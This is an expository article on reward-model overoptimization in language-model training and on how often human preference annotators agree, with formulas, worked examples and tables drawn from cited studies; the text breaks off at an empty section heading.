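# Disagreement among equally trusted evaluators and the definition of overoptimization

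## How overoptimization is measured against a single gold standard

Overoptimization happens when developers train or select an AI system using a proxy for quality and push so far that further gains on the proxy make the system worse by the standard the proxy represents. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With language models, the proxy is usually a second model that scores responses, and the standard is usually human judgment about which responses are better. Because the proxy's scores keep rising, researchers can detect overoptimization only by checking the responses against the standard itself. Experiments usually do this with a single evaluator, which researchers call the gold standard.

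### Policies, comparisons and reward models

The model being trained, called the *policy*, defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Training shifts probability from some responses to others, based on preference comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons of Reddit post summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

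No team can afford a human comparison for every response that a policy writes during training, so developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons they have. This is a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers response $y_0$ to response $y_1$ for prompt $x$:

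$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)}$$

The formula uses the gap between two responses' rewards to predict how likely a labeler is to choose each one. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by one has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by two has an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula also assigns each response one reward regardless of who is choosing. If half the labelers firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, the best fit is a gap of zero, the same as if every labeler had chosen at random.

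In *best-of-n*, the simplest way to use a reward model, the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's parameters don't change, but the procedure behaves like a new policy that produces high-scoring responses more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the policy's responses, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. In both methods the reward model is the *proxy*, the measure that the procedure maximizes.

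The standard measure of drift is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance* between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ over responses $y$ that $\pi$ generates for prompts $x$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the policy hasn't changed.

For best-of-n the KL distance follows from n alone. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. A single draw has density 1 at every $u$, while the best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the best-of-n draws gives

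$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation assumes a continuous ranking, in which the same response never turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, a policy with two equally likely answers can move at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close for long free-text responses, where repeats are rare.

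### The synthetic experiment

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed overoptimization with human labelers. They trained policies under a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' choices. Measuring even one such curve takes a great deal of labeling, though, and finding a law that describes them requires many curves.

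Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgments by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as the preferred one. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then maximized each proxy's score, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed. They normalized the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was 0 and the variance was 1.

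The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, the team found that one formula fits best-of-n and another fits reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early benefit of optimizing and $\beta$ is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The constants differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error, but they also tested the best-of-n form on data collected after they chose it. They chose it using n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning form cannot be right very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

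The *turning point* is the amount of optimization at which the gold score stops rising. For best-of-n the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d^* = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$.

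With invented constants $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the turning point is $d^* = 2$, which is a KL distance of 4 nats. The corresponding number of samples, found by solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$, is about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

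Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. After the peak, the gain declines slowly as n increases, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. It would reach zero only when n reached about 24 million.

Under reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and therefore a later, higher peak. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result. The same KL distance therefore represents different amounts of optimization in the two cases, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods.

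### Later versions of the test

Other researchers soon adopted the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it from openly available models, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In its best-of-n runs, scoring each response by the lowest reward from five proxies removed the downturn. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle of labeling, reward modeling and training four times. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts served as the gold standard, and the formula from reinforcement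 learning fitted the results.

What Gao and colleagues left open was how the attainable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Their argument treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and any other response is an average bet. The best a policy can do is to pick the highest of those 2M, and the highest of m normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Whichever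 limit is lower binds. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the dataset.

The experiment on the data half of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, against 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for M itself. The results for that proxy cannot distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Returns diminish steeply under either form. Increasing the data 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The experiment covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not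 human preferences or actual policy training.

The hump, in which the true reward rises and then falls, is less universal than the early curves suggested. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that differs from the gold score only by a constant does no harm, because it ranks every response correctly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues report reinforcement-learning runs in which the gold score leveled off instead of falling, while 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

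The first part of the curve, at least, has theoretical support. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) show in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that for small KL the gain is approximately $A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\cdot\mathrm{KL}$, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. They checked this against human ratings only up to 0.1 nats, so the result applies to the start of the curve and not to where it peaks.

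### Right by stipulation

In the synthetic experiments, the gold model's scores define quality, so a policy that learns to raise its gold score has improved by definition. Gao and colleagues describe a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the gold labels and what people actually want, and say that their setting does not capture it.

The experiment's samples show how wide the gap between gold scores and human judgment can be. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55. The gold standard therefore ranks the pothole answer highest of the three, although most people who know the riddle would choose the sponge.

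Replacing the gold model with people does not solve the problem, because people disagree. The synthetic studies that account for this disagreement treat it as noise. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate it, and Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. In both cases, each pair still has one right answer, and labels that differ from it are errors. Wang and colleagues came closer to a plural standard by using two gold models from different families, which agreed on 91.4% of calibration pairs, but they then averaged the two scores into one.

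Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard where people disagree about the correct behavior, and that people from the groups the technology affects should help define good behavior. Including them would be fairer and would also give the experimenter several standards to check against.

### Equal standing

A *reference evaluator* is any person, panel or model whose verdict is used to check whether maximizing the proxy helped. Two reference evaluators have *equal standing* for a task when there is no accepted reason to trust one more than the other. A task's *reference set* consists of all the evaluators with equal standing for that task.

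Two evaluators can be equally trusted because they are equally accurate on held-out labels. Wang and colleagues deliberately built such a pair, with one reward model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, each of which picked the preferred response in 79.8% of test pairs. Both models were proxies in their study. A laboratory that wanted to use one of them as the reference evaluator could not choose between them by accuracy, even though they may misjudge different pairs.

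Evaluators are often equally trusted because they have equal credentials. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and trained their labelers to match that judgment. Any two of those researchers had an equal claim to say what a good summary was. Two physicians with the same certification likewise have an equal claim to say whether a medical answer is good.

The third way evaluators can count as equally trusted is by having equal roles in a protocol. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three AI models independently graded the same students' oral exams, and the procedure gave none of them precedence. Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5 gave 13.7 and Claude gave 13.0. Choi and colleagues go further in some of their tests, where one human rater supplies the proxy and the remaining raters supply the gold standard.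 Different raters take turns supplying the proxy, so a rater's role does not depend on who they are.

Two evaluators are equally trusted when the available evidence doesn't favor either one. One may still be better, and new evidence may show this, though it is not always obvious what should count as such evidence. In *RAR^2* (2026), three AI judges each graded the same 100 responses four times, and GPT-6 Astra repeated its total score on 76% of them, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5. That consistency is some reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, but a consistent judge may be repeating the same mistake.

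If the invented example also has a second, equally trusted gold model with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that model's turning point is $d^* = 1.6$, or n of about 34. A developer who goes from 34 samples to 147 raises the first gold score from 0.77 to 0.80 and lowers the second from 0.64 to 0.60. The extra optimization helped by the first standard but was overoptimization by the second, and by assumption there is no accepted reason to side with either. This leaves open how often equally trusted evaluators disagree enough to produce such a conflict, and what "overoptimized" can mean when they do.

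## How often human annotators agree on which answer is better

Two people comparing the same two AI responses typically agree on which is better 60% to 80% of the time. Reward models imitate human judgment, so this rate is directly relevant to whether there is one gold standard or several. The rate alone can't settle the question, since the same percentage can result from annotators applying a shared standard carelessly or from careful annotators holding different standards. It also depends on the number of options and how ties are treated.

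### Agreement statistics

The *agreement rate*, or percent agreement, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict. When more than two people rate an item, researchers usually average the rate over every pair of annotators. The rate is easy to understand, but chance agreement inflates it when annotators have few options. For example, two people who each choose between two responses by tossing a coin agree half the time.

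*Chance-corrected agreement* removes the part that guessing would produce. Most such statistics have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate $p_e$.

*Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators and takes each one's habits as given. If they assign verdict $k$ to shares $a_k$ and $b_k$ of the items, then

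$$p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k.$$

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing ratings. Its usual definition uses disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = 1 - \sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement between verdicts on the same item. $D_e$ is the rate of disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole dataset, which contains $n$ verdicts, $n_k$ of them for option $k$. For numerical ratings, researchers measure the distance between two ratings instead of only whether they differ, so a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

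*Gwet's AC1* assumes that annotators guess on only some items, and that they guess less when one verdict dominates. With $K$ options, and $\pi_k$ for the average share of verdict $k$ across annotators,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

The choice matters most when one verdict is rare. In each of these invented cases, two annotators label 100 responses as harmful or harmless and agree on 92. Of the eight they disagree on, each annotator calls a different four harmful.

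| Both say harmless | Both say harmful | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 92 | 0 | 8 | 92% | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

In the middle case, each annotator calls 6% of the responses harmful. If they chose those responses at random, they would agree 89% of the time, so 92% is only a small improvement. Of the ten responses that either annotator flagged, both flagged only two. This disagreement lowers kappa and alpha but barely affects AC1. AC1 is a fair summary of how often the two annotators reach the same verdict, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether they can find harmful responses.

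Such gaps occur in real data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers report their human annotation, found 79.2% agreement and an alpha of 0.585 overall. Several categories had high agreement but a low alpha, and alpha can turn negative for rare categories, according to the study. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), contractors graded search results, and one rare answer had a kappa of 0.41 but an AC1 of 0.85.

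Pairwise preferences mostly avoid this problem. If the two responses appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, so $p_e$ is close to 0.5 and all three statistics are roughly $2p_o - 1$. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46. Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is above 0.8. On a balanced two-way choice, that requires agreement above 90%, which preference datasets rarely reach.

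### Agreement in preference datasets

Early work on training language models from preferences asked labelers to choose among four options. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), two of the authors labeled 100 queries that paid labelers had also labeled. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time when choosing text by its sentiment and 38% when choosing summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). That is lower than later figures, but guessing among four options would produce only 25% agreement. Corrected for chance, 60% becomes 0.47, the same as 73% agreement on a two-way choice.

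To reduce disagreement between researchers and labelers, Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers. They later dismissed the weakest performers, and they discussed hard cases with labelers in a shared chat room. Labelers then agreed with each other on 72% of the shared comparisons in the training data. On summaries from a single model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4).

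The InstructGPT project got similar results when it applied the method to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently did not make these labelers agree more often.

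Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data came from a looser process. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers rely on their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement. The crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic researchers about 63% of the time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three new annotators judge each of 1,000 helpfulness pairs. The new choices matched the original label 59% of the time, and alpha among the new annotators was 0.25, equivalent to about 62% agreement. The interface blurred all text until the annotator moved a mouse over it, which may have lowered agreement, but the result is close to the original 63%.

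Fifty-eight human judges, most of them graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn answers, that chance was 63% with ties included and 81% without them.

Most of these projects collected one label per comparison, with a small overlap for checking quality. Newer datasets more often have several people label every pair, although their public releases may still merge the votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual ratings behind two of these newer datasets. In MultiPref, annotators said which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, they scored each response separately from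 1 to 5, and the gap between the scores served as the preference. *Diverging Preferences* reports a quadratically weighted kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance, so on a five-step scale, two annotators who strongly prefer opposite responses count sixteen times as much as two who are one step apart.

Their counts of outright conflict are easier to interpret. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators chose opposite winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. Conflicts with significant preferences on both sides were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

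Recent small studies found agreement in the same range. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project that tests automated evaluators of AI agents, three annotators judged 150 pairs and reached an alpha of 0.350. Agreement varied widely between pairs of annotators, with kappa ranging from 0.12 to 0.63. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses for how well they supported the user's agency, with about five ratings per response. Alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320. Two individual workers would probably agree less than that, because an average is steadier than a single rating.

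| Dataset | Who judged | Ratings per item | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Trained contractors | Usually 1, with 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool | Left out | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 screened contractors | Not specified for the figure | Not specified for the figure | 72.6% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers against researchers | 1 crowdworker, plus researchers on a test sample | None; weakest preferences dropped | About 63% |
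| MT-Bench, 2023 | 58 judges, mostly graduate students | Varies | Counted, or left out | 63%, or 81% |
| MultiPref | 227 annotators, some of them domain experts | 4 | Middle of the scale | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators without public IDs | 3–5 | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Anthropic pairs relabeled, 2025 | Crowdworkers | 3 | None | Alpha 0.25 |
| Agent-evaluator pairs, 2026 | 3 annotators | 3 | None | Alpha 0.350 |

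### Why the figures are hard to compare

The rule for counting ties can change an agreement rate by 20 points. Two annotators comparing 100 pairs might name the same winner 50 times and opposite winners 14 times, both call a tie 6 times, and disagree 30 times about whether there is a tie. If a tie counts as a verdict like any other, they agree on 56% of pairs. If a tie called by only one annotator counts as half an agreement, the rate is 71%. If every pair with a tie is dropped, it is 78%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used the half-point rule in its evaluation of the Tülu models and reported 72% agreement on 119 examples. That is close to InstructGPT's 72.6%, but the two figures may mean quite different things.

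Dropping ties also removes many of the pairs that people find hardest, and other filters remove them more directly. The original HelpSteer2 release left out about 2,000 of the 12,000 pairs because they had high disagreement, so anyone who uses that release to compute agreement gets higher agreement than Zhang and colleagues did. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. In *PADMÉ*, filtering the pairs raised alpha from 0.350 to 0.383.

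Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A single overall question leaves each person to decide how to weigh helpfulness against risk. The student annotators in *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. Zhang and colleagues inferred the HelpSteer2 preferences from separate scores instead of using direct comparisons. The survey of human feedback cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings often conflict with those from rankings.

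Training makes annotators more alike, and is partly meant to. A project that keeps labelers because they agree with its researchers will report higher agreement, whether or not its labels are better. Some protocols also give annotators the same evidence. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate guideline for each pair, required a search engine for factual claims, and had annotators use an AI model to run code and check it. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web addresses. When Stiennon's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion corrects oversights, but it also lets one person persuade another, and the 95% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

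The difficulty of the pairs may matter most for overoptimization. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, but about 65% when comparing two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human choices less accurately when both responses scored highly, though they point out that such pairs also tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to tell apart. To find a turning point, an experimenter has to compare policies optimized by slightly different amounts, whose responses will often be similar. An agreement rate measured on easy pairs will overstate how well people agree on these comparisons.

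### How consistent annotators are with themselves

Some disagreement between two people may come from each being unsure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once in two datasets. In PRISM, participants score chatbot replies in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

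The paper reports 683 cases in PRISM in which one person rated two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, so the rest may reflect real differences in quality. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure seems to come from a much larger pool. In that pool, the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely related or identical. If the rate measured inconsistency, it should fall as the items become more alike. PRISM participants often score several models' replies to the same prompt, and differences in quality among those replies would explain why the rate stays flat.

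The team kept only exact repeats (the same prompt, response and model), which left 44 cases with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the team had already discarded the repeats whose scores were close.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that its team judged to be the same request in different words. In 281 cases, the same annotator rated both versions. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and in 24% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The reactor request's average rating was also 15 points lower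 in one wording than in the other, so some of the inconsistency was a shared reaction to the wording, which averaging over more people would not remove.

Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be due to the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a laboratory that trusts self-consistent annotators more than others would get different safety verdicts.

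Both datasets use numerical scores, and neither includes how often a person would make the same choice if shown the same two answers again. That rate is needed to interpret an agreement rate such as 73%.

### Two explanations for 73% agreement

Suppose that two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. One explanation is that every pair has a truly better response and each annotator independently identifies it with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

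$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. The other explanation is that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the remaining 54%. Two annotators chosen at random then agree on every unanimous pair and on half of the divided ones:

$$0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.73$$

Correcting for chance doesn't help. If each position wins half the time, kappa and alpha are 0.46 under both explanations.

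If there is a shared truth, the majority of three annotators is right 93% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 99.6% of the time. If people are evenly divided, adding annotators only gives a more precise measure of the division. Two large panels recruited in the same way would have equal standing, yet they would pick opposite winners on half of the divided pairs, which is 27% of all pairs.

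Studies commonly ask three people to judge each pair of answers, but three votes cannot distinguish between the explanations. A unanimous vote contains three agreeing pairs of annotators and a 2–1 vote contains one, so the share of unanimous votes depends only on the agreement rate $a$ and equals $(3a-1)/2$. In *PADMÉ*, for example, 51% of votes were unanimous, which gives no information beyond the alpha of 0.350. With four or more votes per pair of answers, the explanations predict different results.

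| Votes per pair | Outcome | Shared truth, 84% accuracy | 46% unanimous, 54% divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same verdict | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | Unanimous | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 4 | Split 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | Unanimous | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | Split 6–4 or 5–5 | 6% | 35% |

The summarization data also allow a rough test of whether labelers who disagree are making mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair had a truly better summary that labelers sometimes misjudged, agreement should have risen to 78%. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it should not have risen at all. The result is good evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't prove the first, because majority votes also become more stable when most people have the same taste.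 If 84% of readers prefer the shorter of two summaries, a large panel will reliably choose it, even though the other 16% have not made a mistake.

Repeat ratings by the same person can separate mistakes from tastes. If annotators disagree because they make independent mistakes, someone who sees a pair again after forgetting it will make the same choice only 73% of the time, the same rate at which two different annotators agree. If they disagree because of settled tastes, each person will repeat their choice almost every time but still agree with others only 73% of the time. Annotators might also have no preference on the divided pairs and choose at random. They would then also repeat themselves 73% of the time overall, but all their reversals would fall on the divided pairs, and identifying those pairs requires many ratings of each one. Even with both repeat ratings and many ratings per pair,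 someone who misreads the instructions the same way each time will look like someone with a settled taste.

Few public datasets contain either kind. For *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) wanted several ratings per item and used only MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because so little else was available. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so their ratings can't be tracked across items. MultiPref has four ratings per pair, just enough to count 2–2 splits, but ties complicate the count and the published 39% combines those splits with 3–1 votes. Huang and colleagues estimate the average reliability of MultiPref annotators at 0.646, compared with 0.33 for guessing among the three verdicts. Their method assumes that every pair has a true preference, and it would assign reliability scores even if the population were evenly divided.

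Collecting some repeat ratings can take little extra work. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured each annotator's self-consistency by asking five of the questions twice.

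## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may choose different responses because one made a mistake, because they read the request differently, or because their tastes or values differ. Extra votes cancel out random mistakes, and a clearer prompt can settle what the user wanted, but two careful people with different values will keep disagreeing however many times they rate the same pair of responses.

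### Four sources of disagreement

All four occur in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets for which Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings. Most of the prompts came from real users.

One user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, which is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. An annotator who notices the error will probably mark the response down, while one who is tired or doesn't know the mathematics may not. Missing the error counts as a slip because the annotator would change the verdict after learning the facts.

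Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database software. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a database command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes this kind of ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. Instructions to annotators are often vague. For example, annotators told to choose the more helpful response must each decide whether a longer answer is more helpful.

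Taste probably explains most disagreement about the next pair of responses. A user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of things to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both answers are sound, and the choice depends on how much someone wants to read.

Values matter more in an example where a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected physical discipline altogether, and the other began to list methods. Annotators who fully understand both responses can still disagree about which is better, because they differ on whether hitting an animal is ever acceptable or whether an AI system should help with it.

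These causes can be hard for an observer to tell apart. An annotator who picks the short necklace answer may prefer brevity, or may not have read the long one to the end.

### How common each cause is

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes they saw into ten categories. Three of them then applied the categories to 50 new disagreements from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa with only identical sets of causes counted as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. These scores are moderate, so another team might sort the same examples somewhat differently.

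| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
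| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Many disagreements had more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length was the most common cause. Disagreements about safety appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the share of disagreements that comes from values depends heavily on what users ask.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, since factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Their taxonomy has no category for an annotator who misread a response or clicked carelessly, because its "errors" category covers only mistakes in the responses. They inferred the causes by reading the examples, and two responses nearly always differ in length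 or format, so they could find a plausible explanation even when the real cause was an annotator's mistake. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show how often such differences occur without causing disagreement.

The sample also left out disagreements in which every annotator had only a slight preference, which are where careless or arbitrary choices are most likely. The shares are imprecise too, since a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 examples and 11 with 50.

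### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

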